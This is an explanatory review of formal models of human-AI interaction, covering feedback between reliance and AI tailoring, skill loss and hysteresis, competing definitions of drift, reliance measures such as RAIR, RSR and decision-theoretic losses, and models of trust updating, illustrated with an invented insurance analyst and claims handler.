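# Formal models of how people and AI systems change each other: reliance, coupling and drift

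## What does it mean to model a person and an AI system as one changing system?

As people repeatedly use an AI system, their trust in it (how well they expect it to perform) changes, their skill at the task grows or fades, and their beliefs can shift. These changes affect how they use the system the next time, and some systems adapt to their users in turn. Formal models of human-AI interaction describe this process with equations, mostly using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change by a rule. Experiments on generative AI usually cover a session or a few weeks, while worries such as lasting loss of skill concern effects over years, and models are one way to reason about that gap.

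In an invented example, an analyst at an insurance firm starts using an AI assistant to classify claims. In week one, she works out each claim herself and then checks the assistant's answer. By week six, she reads the assistant's answer and approves it. Her employer scores a sample of her work in both weeks and gets 85% each time. Without the assistant, she would have scored 70% in week one and 64% in week six. A colleague who started at the same level and never had the assistant has reached 72% by week six through ordinary practice. Both scores of 85% are correct, but her employer can't use them to tell the two weeks apart.

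Most trials of such tools don't address how users' behaviour changes over repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm assistance, over half of them medical, and found only 51 that did. They define four effects that a better trial would separate. Suppose the colleague, given the assistant for the first time in week six, would score 87%. The immediate effect of assistance is then 87 − 72 = 15 points. The habituation effect, which compares someone who has had help all along with someone getting it for the first time, is 85 − 87 = −2 points. The sum of these is the global effect, 13 points, which is what an ordinary trial usually aims to measure. The skilling effect compares people working alone, with and without a history of assistance, and is 64 − 72 = −8 points.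 Wang and Baiocchi define all four as averages over many decision-makers, since any two people could differ for other reasons.

### State, update rule and coupling

A *state*, written $z_t$, is the set of variables that at time $t$ determine how the modelled system changes next. The *update rule* $F$ turns one week's state into the next week's: $z_{t+1} = F(z_t)$. If two people are in the same state and the same things happen to them, the model must give them the same future, chance aside, so $z_t$ must contain everything about their pasts that still affects their futures. Assisted accuracy is not enough to serve as the state, because the analyst had 85% in both weeks but different prospects.

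Months of use, a common measure of experience, probably fails it too. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 2023 and 2024. Habits of phrasing settled within a handful of sessions, and the wordings a user tried early recurred 5 to 50 times more often later on. Two people with six months behind them can therefore have quite different repertoires. (The logs show how people worded requests, which is some distance from skill or trust, and they cannot establish causes.)

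*Coupling* means that one party's next state depends on the other's present state, and $b$ will stand for its strength. When the dependence runs in both directions, there is *feedback*: a change in the analyst affects the assistant, which then affects her. Zhu and colleagues also saw users return to exploring new phrasings when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This looks like coupling from system to user, although users chose when to switch, so a curious mood could explain both the switch and the exploring.

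Some papers take "one system" further than this. In *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, Davis (2026) argues that the primary unit of analysis should be the interaction rather than the person or the model. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes human-AI pairs as composite cognitive entities and sorts them by the complexity of the AI system, the degree of human control and the depth of exchange. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), human and machine run the same control loop on a shared task. A dynamical model can assume less. It can keep separate variables for the analyst and the assistant, with the modeller claiming only that nobody can predict either one for long without the other.

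### Two stable parts, one unstable whole

Let $x_t$ be the analyst's reliance, meaning how often she acts on the assistant's output (a formal definition has to settle what counts as acting on it). Let $y_t$ be how closely the assistant tailors its answers to her past choices. Measure both as distances from their usual levels, so that the pair $(0, 0)$ is an *equilibrium* $z^*$, a state that the model does not leave once there: $F(z^*) = z^*$. Now suppose

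$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + b\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = b\,x_t + 0.8\,y_t .$$

The 0.8 means that each party, left alone, loses a fifth of any remaining disturbance each week. An equilibrium is *stable* if small disturbances die out, as they do here when $b = 0$.

Adding the two equations, and then subtracting them, shows what coupling does. Each week the sum $x + y$ is multiplied by $0.8 + b$ and the difference $x - y$ by $0.8 - b$. These multipliers are the system's *eigenvalues*, written $\lambda$. Disturbances fade only if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size. With $b = 0.1$ the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.7, so disturbances fade. With $b = 0.3$ they are 1.1 and 0.5, and almost any disturbance eventually grows by 10% a week, even though each party on its own is as stable as before.

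Here is what happens after a busy week pushes the analyst's reliance up by one unit:

| Week | $b=0$: $x$, $y$ | $b=0.1$: $x$, $y$ | $b=0.3$: $x$, $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.51, 0 | 0.54, 0.19 | 0.73, 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.33, 0 | 0.38, 0.21 | 0.82, 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.11, 0 | 0.19, 0.16 | 1.30, 1.30 |

In the right-hand column, her reliance falls for three weeks, then starts to rise, and does not pass its starting value until week eight. An investigator who measured only the analyst and stopped at week three would report a recovery. They would miss the problem because by then it is visible only in $y$.

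Recovery slows well before the coupling reaches its tipping value of $b = 0.2$. With no coupling, a disturbance takes about three weeks to halve. At $b = 0.1$, the slower-fading part of it takes between six and seven weeks. The two couplings can also differ. If they are $b_1$ and $b_2$, the eigenvalues are $0.8 \pm \sqrt{b_1 b_2}$, so whether a disturbance fades depends only on their product. If either coupling is zero, the disturbance always fades, however strong the other is. If the signs differ (the assistant tailors *less* as she leans on it more), couplings of 0.3 and −0.3 produce a fading oscillation instead of growth.

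Real update rules are rarely linear, but a smooth rule is approximately linear close to an equilibrium, so modellers compute eigenvalues from the table of its local slopes, called the Jacobian. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) uses this method on a model of human cognition, data quality and model capability. Models like this one run in continuous time, where an equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The equilibrium with high human capability loses stability when the amount of thinking people hand over to AI reaches a critical level.

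### More than one equilibrium

When the linear example is unstable, reliance grows forever, but nobody can rely on an assistant for more than 100% of her claims. A realistic model therefore has to be nonlinear, and a nonlinear model can have several equilibria. *Bistability* means that two of them, $z^*_1$ and $z^*_2$, are stable. Each has a *basin of attraction*, $\mathcal{B}(z^*)$, the set of starting states that lead to it.

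*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models skill and AI use together. Its workers do a task either alone or with AI. Skill rises towards a maximum in those who work alone and falls towards a floor in those who use AI. AI-assisted output loses value as more people produce it, because it becomes less original, and workers tend to copy whoever is doing better. If lost skill pushes workers towards AI more strongly than crowding pushes them away, by a margin that depends on how often they switch at random, then the population can settle in either of two states when the benefit of AI falls within a certain range: few AI users with high average skill, or many with low average skill.

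In the illustrative setting, a fully skilled person working alone earns 1, AI assistance starts at 0.6, and skill can fall to zero. Without random switching, the equations have an unstable equilibrium at about 53% adoption and an average skill of 0.47. The border between the basins is a curve through that point, so two populations with equal adoption but unequal skill can end up in opposite states. As the benefit of AI slowly rises, the population stays mostly autonomous until the benefit reaches about 0.925, then jumps to high adoption. The benefit then has to fall to about 0.325 before the population returns to being mostly autonomous. Because of this gap, called *hysteresis*, restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. These results hold within a model with chosen parameters.

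### Drift, and from what?

"Drift" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they invite different responses.

In the theory of random processes, drift is the trend term. Write $x_{t+1} = x_t + v + \sigma\varepsilon_t$, where $v$ is the drift, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. A high $v$ is not necessarily bad. In the drift-diffusion model, for example, a person choosing between two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the drift is the average speed of accumulation. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) mentions this model among the standard models of cognition. Chance can also produce a change that looks like drift. After $t$ weeks, the trend has moved the score by $vt$, while chance has typically moved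 it by $\sigma\sqrt{t}$. If chance shifts the analyst's unaided skill by 3 points a week, then over five weeks chance alone would typically move it 6.7 points, which is more than the 6 she lost.

Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems usually use "drift" for a change in the data, meaning that the distribution of cases $P_t$ no longer matches an earlier $P_0$. For example, a storm season changes the mix of insurance claims, and accuracy falls even though neither the analyst nor the assistant has changed.

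The remaining meaning of drift is gradual departure from a norm, and it depends entirely on how one specifies the norm. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) specify theirs unusually explicitly in *Drift No More?*. They had language models play customers in simulated service conversations and, at each turn, compared each model's probabilities for the next word fragment with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which was given the customer's original goal. They measured the difference using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. The divergence settled around a level instead of climbing. For one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, they estimated that level at 20.4, and at 17.6 when they inserted reminders of the goal. Because the reference is another model, the 20.4 combines departure from the goal with the ordinary difference between two models, and a constant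 difference is not drift. They acknowledge that GPT-4.1 is no ground truth, and they add other quality checks. They also interpret the tendency of high divergence to precede a drop as evidence of a restoring force, but pure noise around a fixed average would show the same pattern.

Davis defines "interactional drift" as gradual transformation in the quality, balance or coherence of an interaction, and allows that it may strengthen the collaboration. The definition gives no reference point, so every lasting change counts as drift. The analyst's scores show why a reference point is needed. Her unaided score is 6 points below where she began and 8 below her colleague's, but if the firm requires 60%, she still meets the requirement. We can't say whether or how far she has drifted without choosing one of these three reference points. The reference point can也 move. Zhu and colleagues cite work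 on "criteria drift", in which users' standards of quality shift with the outputs they see. Measured against a standard that has shifted in this way, a real decline could go undetected.

### What an episode leaves behind

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, build the choice of reference into their definition. They separate the output of an episode, $Y_t$, from the human state carried into the next one, $X_{t+1}$ (their capitals have nothing to do with $x$ and $y$ above). The state may include competence, judgement, reliance, metacognition, acquired biases and agency. Both the output and the next state depend on the present human state, the AI system, the task and the *interaction policy*, meaning how the help arrives: answer first, say, or hints first. The *residual human state* effect is a difference between two histories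 at a stated time $\tau$ after the interaction ends:

$$\Delta X^{\mathrm{res}}(\Gamma, \Gamma^c; \tau) = X_\tau(\Gamma) - X_\tau(\Gamma^c),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the history of interest and $\Gamma^c$ the comparison. Switching off the analyst's assistant costs her 21 points, from 85% to 64%. That is mostly the loss of a useful tool. The residual effect on her competence, with her colleague as the comparison, is −8. The comparison need not be free of AI, either; it could be the same assistant showing its answer only after she has committed to her own.

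Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues examine each of the framework's four propositions in one existing study. One proposition is that an interaction history can leave several consequences, good and bad. Medical students who had trained with an AI that was systematically wrong on one type of case later erred on 26% of such cases when working unaided, compared with 1% for controls, but did very slightly better on the other cases. A single shifted decision threshold could produce both results. Another proposition is that the policy matters. In a separate diagnostic task, students who had received feedback after every trial later scored about 8 percentage points higher on a hidden criterion than students who had received only advice. But the right answer to all those cases was "positive", so a greater readiness to say yes would also explain the difference.

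The proposition closest to the analyst's case is that performance with assistance does not show what a person can do later. In high-school mathematics classes, an AI tutor raised practice scores by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. On an unaided exam minutes later, the estimated difference was −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.042 to 0.033. This rules out a large carry-over from practice to the exam, but it does not show that the tutored students and the control group learned the same amount, or how they would perform a month later.

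The last proposition is that effects change with time. In the reanalysis behind it, a tailored AI dialogue lowered belief among 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology by 36.6 points out of 100 relative to a neutral AI chat. Two months later the gap was 20.8 points. Only 6.0 points of the 15.8-point narrowing came from belief rebounding in the treated group. The other 9.8 came from the neutral group, whose belief fell without any correction, perhaps partly because the experimenters had picked each person's most extreme belief, which tends to look milder on a second measurement. This split assumes that people who dropped out resembled those who stayed.

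The framework is deliberately incomplete. It includes an update rule for the human state but gives no formula for that rule, so it makes no numerical predictions. It has no update rule for the AI and takes the sequence of AI systems and policies as given. None of the four studies was designed to test the framework.

### Four questions for any model

Jolakoski and colleagues track fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems), crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge) and the capability of machines. Their model omits trust, so it does not distinguish a person who has lost a skill from one who still has it but has stopped using it.

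Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. That assumption is reasonable for a licensed diagnostic tool but doubtful for a chatbot whose maker updates it during the study.

If only the person adapts, the loop between the person and the AI system is open, so the kind of instability in the linear example cannot arise between them. It may still arise within the person, if lower skill leads to more reliance and more reliance leads to lower skill.

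The results of these models can depend on how fast each part of the system changes. Jolakoski and colleagues assume that machine capability settles much faster than human cognition changes, so they replace capability with its settled value and study two equations instead of three. This simplification becomes less accurate as the two speeds get closer. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, the forecast depends on how fast people switch between working alone and using AI, relative to how fast their skills change. When switching is much faster, everyone's skill stays similar and the population locks in to AI more firmly. When people stick with one way of working, lock-in weakens, and the population can split into highly skilled people who work alone and others who depend on the AI.

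## When does a person rely on an AI system, and when is that appropriate?

In week six, the insurance analyst reads the assistant's answers and approves them. An observer could count her approvals without asking her anything. Whether she expects the assistant to be right is a separate question, and an observer who knew the answer still couldn't infer how often she approves.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude. A person may follow the advice of a bank adviser they distrust because they have no better option, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. Definitions of trust vary. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which goes further than expecting good performance, but also treats reliance as acting on the advice.

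Trust and reliance are loosely correlated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a questionnaire about trust and intention to rely on the system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at $r = 0.425$. This accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Random error in either measure would weaken the correlation, so the real link may be stronger. Even so, trust scores are a poor substitute for reliance in a model whose equations require it.

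### Counting who followed whom

Suppose a claims handler judges whether each of 100 claims is genuine or fraudulent. He writes down his own answer, sees the AI system's answer, and then gives a final one. He and the AI system agree on 70 claims and are both right on 60 of them. They disagree on the other 30, and because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the two is right each time. The AI system is right on 20 of these claims and the handler on 10. The handler alone would therefore get 70 claims right, and the AI system alone would get 80.

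On the disputed claims, he switches to the AI system's answer on 14 of the 20 where the system is right and on 4 of the 10 where it is wrong. He never changes an answer that the AI system agrees with. His final score is $60 + 14 + 6 = 80$.

For each claim, let $h$ be his first answer, $a$ the AI system's advice, $f$ his final answer and $c$ the correct one, and let $\#$ mean "the number of tasks on which". The *agreement rate* is the share of all tasks that end in agreement with the AI system:

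$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\#(f = a)}{\text{all tasks}} = \frac{88}{100}.$$

Seventy of those 88 agreements existed before he saw any advice, so this number mostly reflects how alike he and the AI system are. The *switch rate* counts only the tasks on which they first disagreed:

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\#(f = a,\; h \neq a)}{\#(h \neq a)} = \frac{18}{30} = 60\%.$$

When the answers are quantities, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The *weight of advice* measures how far they go:

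$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|f - h|}{|a - h|}.$$

If the handler first estimates a repair at £1,000, the AI system suggests £2,000, and he settles on £1,400, the weight is 0.4. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. With yes-or-no answers, it can only be 0 or 1 on each disputed task, and its average over those tasks is the switch rate.

The correct answer $c$ appears in none of these formulas, so they measure reliance without any judgement on whether it was wise. Schemmer and colleagues bring it in with a pair of measures, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR):

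$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\#(h \neq c,\; a = c,\; f = c)}{\#(h \neq c,\; a = c)} = \frac{14}{20} = 0.70,$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\#(h = c,\; a \neq c,\; f = c)}{\#(h = c,\; a \neq c)} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60.$$

RAIR is the share of a person's correctable mistakes that the person corrects by following the AI system. RSR is the share of a person's correct first answers that the person keeps when the AI system contradicts them. Schemmer and colleagues exclude tasks on which the AI system confirms the person's first answer, because it is then impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI system or on their own judgment.

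They use two numbers because it is easy to raise either one by lowering the other. A person who always follows the AI system gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. A person who follows it on a random 60% of disputed tasks gets about 0.6 and 0.4. The two numbers add up to 1 on average for anyone whose choices don't depend on who is right. The handler's add up to 1.3, and the extra 0.3 is a rough measure of his ability to tell good advice from bad. But it is weak evidence, because if he had followed the AI system on 18 of the 30 disputed claims at random, he would still have accepted at least 14 of its right answers about 12% of the time.

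This check is useful for interpreting experiments on explanations. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations that listed the important features of a case (99% interval). RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with explanations that included examples than with no explanation (95% interval). The two changes can't simply be added because the comparison groups differ, but people who had only become more compliant would produce the same pattern.

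A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at spotting an AI system's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. There was no sign that explanations affected compliance differently for right and wrong advice. If an AI system is right more often than not, complying more with all its advice, right or wrong, will improve the combined score.

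### Good decisions that turn out badly

Most studies call reliance appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition lacks statistical grounding. The person deciding does not know which advice is right. Suppose that on one type of claim the AI system is right 95% of the time and the handler 60%, and he cannot tell which claims it gets wrong. He should follow its advice on all of them. He will be wrong one time in 20, and the usual definition classes each of those errors as over-reliance.

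The definition also doesn't distinguish between two different failings. The handler might be wrong about the AI system's overall accuracy, which his employer could correct by showing him the system's test results. Or he might know its overall accuracy and still misjudge the claim in front of him, in which case the test results won't help much and he may need better incentives or a better display of the evidence. The definition gives no weight to how much was at stake either, because it only sorts decisions into right and wrong. Following the AI system on a claim where the two are about equally reliable counts the same as following it on one where the handler is far more reliable.

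Guo and colleagues point out that the definition can lead to contradictions. In several experiments, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI system alone, which suggests that they followed the advice too little. Yet the experimenters traced the lost accuracy mainly to people accepting wrong advice, which counts as following it too much. The handler's record is similarly puzzling. Of his 20 final errors, 14 agree with the AI system, so he looks over-reliant. But among the disputed claims, the AI system is right on 20 and he follows it on only 18, so he also looks under-reliant.

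Schemmer and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They note that if an AI system's errors have no detectable pattern, the best policy is always to follow whichever party is better on average. They then restrict their measures to settings where many errors have a pattern that people could learn. Other work does not separate the two ideas. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as a tendency to follow an accurate system and disregard an inaccurate one. They then specify that an accurate system is one that does better than people would, and that people should ideally disregard the system every time it makes a mistake. On the claims where the system is 95% accurate, the handler cannot satisfy both halves of that definition.

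### Measuring against an ideal decision-maker

Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as a probability:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\,f = a \mid a \neq h\,].$$

For the handler this is 0.6, the same as his switch rate. The new element is a comparison with a rational decision-maker who sees both the person's answer and the AI system's, must choose one of them, and knows how likely each is to be right given the information available. The *appropriate reliance level* $\gamma^r$ is the rate at which this decision-maker follows the AI system when the two answers differ. A person over-relies if their $\gamma$ is higher than $\gamma^r$ and under-relies if it is lower.

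Their framework then compares four expected scores:

- $R_\varnothing$, the *rational baseline*, is the best score available without looking at individual cases. It comes from always following the AI system or always following the person, whichever is better.
- $R$, the *rational benchmark*, is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who uses the information about each case.
- $R^m$, the *mis-reliant benchmark*, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI system exactly as often as the real person did, but picks the best cases for it.
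- $B$ is the real person's score.

The gap $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$ is the most that choosing case by case can add to the better of the two parties. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}.$$

*Reliance loss* comes from following the AI system too often or too seldom. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong cases.

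Suppose, for simplicity, that the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right. Always following the AI system gives the baseline of 80. The benchmark is $60 + 30 = 90$, which requires following the AI system on 20 of the 30 disputed claims, so the appropriate level is 67%. At the handler's level of 60%, the best choice is to follow the AI system on 18 claims where it is right and keep his own answers on the other 12, where he is right on 10. That gives $60 + 18 + 10 = 88$. His reliance loss is therefore $(90 - 88)/10 = 0.2$ and his discrimination loss is $(88 - 80)/10 = 0.8$. Under-reliance explains only 2 of the 10 claims he could have gained.

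With the same reliance level and the worst possible choice of claims, he would have scored 68. Because the gap between 68 and 88 is large, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns against treating reliance and decision quality as interchangeable. Guo and colleagues measure losses in points scored for a related reason. If the person and the AI system were both no better than a coin toss, every reliance level would do equally well, and being far from the "appropriate" level would not lower the score.

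### The benchmark depends on what people can know

The scores of 90 and 88 depend on hindsight. In the framework, the ideal decision-maker makes the best use of the available information but may still make many errors. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a claim comes with photographs. Of the 30 disputed claims, 18 have photographs, and the AI system is right on 15 of those. The other 12 have none, and the handler is right on 7 of them. If these proportions hold in the long run, the best policy is to follow the AI system on claims with photographs and the handler on the rest, for a score of $60 + 15 + 7 = 82$.

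| What distinguishes the disputed claims | Appropriate reliance level | Best score | Best score at 60% reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hindsight | 67% | 90 | 88 |
| Photographs only | 60% | 82 | 82 |
| Nothing | 100% | 80 | 76 |

The handler behaves the same way in every row. Judged with full hindsight, he relies slightly too little. If photographs are the only clue, his reliance level is exactly right, and his whole shortfall, now just 2 claims, is discrimination loss. If nothing distinguishes the claims, he should follow the AI system every time. (In that row $\Delta$ is zero, so the two losses are undefined, and his score of 80 is higher than the 76 expected from someone choosing blindly. Either he was lucky or he could see something that the modeller left out.) Whether people over-rely on an AI system therefore depends on what they could have known, and a statement that they do needs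 to specify this.

Experimenters rarely know that exactly. If each case is a different text, the data contain only one outcome for each, so nobody can estimate how often the AI system is right on texts just like it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat the outcomes in the data as if they were certain, which is the hindsight in the top row. For the lower bound, they group similar cases into clusters and find the best choice for each cluster. They test the result on data held back from the clustering, to avoid clusters so small that they fit only chance.

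### Three experiments, analysed again

One of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalyse is a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which used four-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The experimenters chose an AI system about as accurate as the participants and compared its advice without explanations to its advice with three different kinds of explanation. In all four conditions, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not improve performance by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people over-rely on the AI.

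In every condition, participants followed the AI system more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark, so this excess lowered their performance only slightly. Following the AI system on the wrong questions lowered it far more. If that is right, making people more suspicious of the AI system would address only the smaller problem.

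However, the main analysis uses the upper bound, so its discrimination loss includes errors that nobody could have avoided with the information on the screen. Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation with clustered cases, and discrimination loss was again the larger of the two. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the estimated size of the gap.

A reanalysis of a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, found that the AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained very little from consulting the participants. An experiment like this can show whether people defer enough, but it has almost no chance of showing that people and AI systems do better together than the AI system alone.

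Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a study by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), in which people assessed a defendant's risk of re-arrest. Some saw the AI system's recommendation immediately, while others gave their own assessment first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that those who judged first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. RAIR and RSR require people to judge first, so measuring reliance with them may bring it closer to the appropriate level.

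Other researchers use the procedure for that purpose. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports a typical two-stage experiment in which participants answer a logic question, see the AI system's choice and may then revise their own. Its survey of earlier work lists the same arrangement among the "cognitive forcing functions" that reduce over-reliance. By week six, the analyst no longer works out an answer before reading the assistant's, so she has no $h$ to record. If her employer made her write one down, she would be back to working as she did in week one.

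### How far studies disagree

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies. Ten of these follow what they call the traditional view, in which following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two follow a "dominance" view, in which what matters is whether the AI system's influence helped or harmed the decision.

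The same case can get conflicting labels. When the handler replaces his wrong answer with the AI system's right one, that is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" for Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. When he and the AI system are both wrong and he keeps his answer, he has over-relied in the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues do not count the case.

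The numbers differ just as much. The AI system is wrong on 20 of the 100 claims, and the handler's final answer matches it on 14 of those, so his over-reliance is 70% by the traditional definition. Counting only the claims he had right at first gives 4 out of 10, or 40%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides those 4 by all the initial disagreements, which gives 13%. A reader who found these figures in separate papers would probably think they described very different people.

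(Their list of formulas needs care in other places too. It has the weight of advice upside down, and its version of RSR has the same numerator and denominator, so it would always equal 1.)

Of the 22 studies, 16 report accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 under-reliance. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in 7 studies, a negative effect in 5 and no clear effect in 6. Some of this variation must come from real differences between the interventions and tasks, but it is hard to tell how much without a shared measure. Twenty of the studies used participants without relevant expertise, and 7 only simulated the AI system. Most of the studies measured reliance in one-off interactions, so they provide little evidence about how it changes with experience.

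### Beyond a choice between two answers

In the experiments so far, a person ends up with either their own answer or the AI system's. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describe this kind of reliance as a selector, meaning that $f$ must equal $h$ or $a$. That excludes compromises, such as the handler's £1,400 repair estimate, and cases where two parties discuss a case and reach a diagnosis that neither had proposed. Schemmer and colleagues set such cases aside as collaboration, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not suit continuous answers.

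*Complementarity* is a broader standard that allows any final answer. A person and an AI system meet it when they make smaller errors together than either makes alone. The handler and the AI system do not meet it, since his 80 only equals the system's 80. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which people with AI help often beat people alone but on average did not beat the better of the person and the AI system working alone. The combination fell short of the better party in prediction tasks but beat it in creative tasks.

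Ferrario and colleagues also criticise complementarity, and several of their points apply equally to RAIR, RSR and the loss measures. An investigator needs the correct answer to compute any of these, so can do so only afterwards. The handler cannot use last month's RAIR of 0.70 to decide the claim on his desk today. An average can also conceal that one group of claimants suffers most of the errors. None of the scores accounts for the resources needed to achieve them. If photographs are the only clue, the handler's independent judgement on 100 claims can add at most 2 correct decisions to those the firm would get by always following the AI system. Whether that is worth his time depends on how much a wrong decision costs.

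They propose treating a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a working arrangement is reliable, alongside proper validation, training and monitoring. Such evidence gives patients or regulators a reason to accept the arrangement's results, but the person using the AI system must still decide in each case whether to rely on it.

The personal and moral questions in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* may have no correct answer, and Raees and Papangelis make the same point about much of what generative AI produces. Researchers can still calculate a switch rate in these cases, but they would need some other standard of a good decision to call the reliance appropriate.

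All these measures also take the person's own first answer as given. If the analyst's unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 64% while the assistant stays the same, she will usually do better by following the assistant more often. She could therefore rely on it appropriately every week and still lose the skill that made her own judgement useful.

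## How do trust and reliance change with experience?

Measures of reliance can show that the insurance analyst came to approve the assistant's answers, but not why. Researchers try to explain such changes with models of trust dynamics, which treat trust as a state updated by each new experience of a system. Some also include a rule for predicting reliance from trust. These models were developed for pumps, drones and automated cars, mostly in experiments where people could see whether the machine had worked, whereas people who ask a chatbot a question often can't see whether the answer is right.

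### Trust that carries over

In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, recount that participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40, when it failed. Lee and Moray then modelled trust on trial $t$ as a function of trust on the trial before, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred:

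$$T_t = f(T_{t-1},\ \text{output}_t,\ \text{fault}_t).$$

Because $T_{t-1}$ appears on the right, a fault can keep trust low for several trials after the pump has started working again. The simplest equation with this property is the first-order linear model,

$$T_{k+1} = a\,T_k + b\,P_k + c,$$

where $P_k$ is the system's performance on task $k$ and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the share of present trust that carries over. If performance stays constant at $P$, trust approaches $(bP + c)/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.9$, it covers half the remaining distance in about seven tasks. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, cite an experiment in which the average person's trust settled down in roughly this way. But the equation also implies that a good performance raises trust exactly as much as an equally bad one lowers it, and that the hundredth experience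 has as much effect as the first. Later models drop one or both of these assumptions.

Lee and Moray (1994) added self-confidence, a person's expectation of how well they would do the job themselves. Gao and Lee (2006) then extended decision field theory, in which a preference builds up over time until the person acts, to operators who choose between automatic and manual control. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) lists Gao and Lee's model as one in which trust and self-confidence vary continuously while reliance is discrete. When a model includes self-confidence, reliance can change while trust stays the same. For example, an operator who gets better at running a pump by hand may switch off an automatic controller that she trusts as much as ever.

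### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang represent trust after task $i$ by a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Its shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which work like running totals of good and bad experience. The model's prediction is the mean:

$$\hat{T}_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}, \qquad (\alpha_i, \beta_i) = \begin{cases} (\alpha_{i-1} + w^s,\ \beta_{i-1}) & \text{after a success,} \\ (\alpha_{i-1},\ \beta_{i-1} + w^f) & \text{after a failure.} \end{cases}$$

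Suppose a person starts at $(5, 5)$, and that successes add 1 while failures add 2. A success on the first task would raise trust from 0.50 to 0.55, and a failure would lower it to 0.42. If the system succeeds on exactly 80% of tasks, trust develops like this:

| Tasks | Successes, failures | $\alpha$, $\beta$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 8, 2 | 13, 9 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 80, 20 | 85, 45 | 0.65 |
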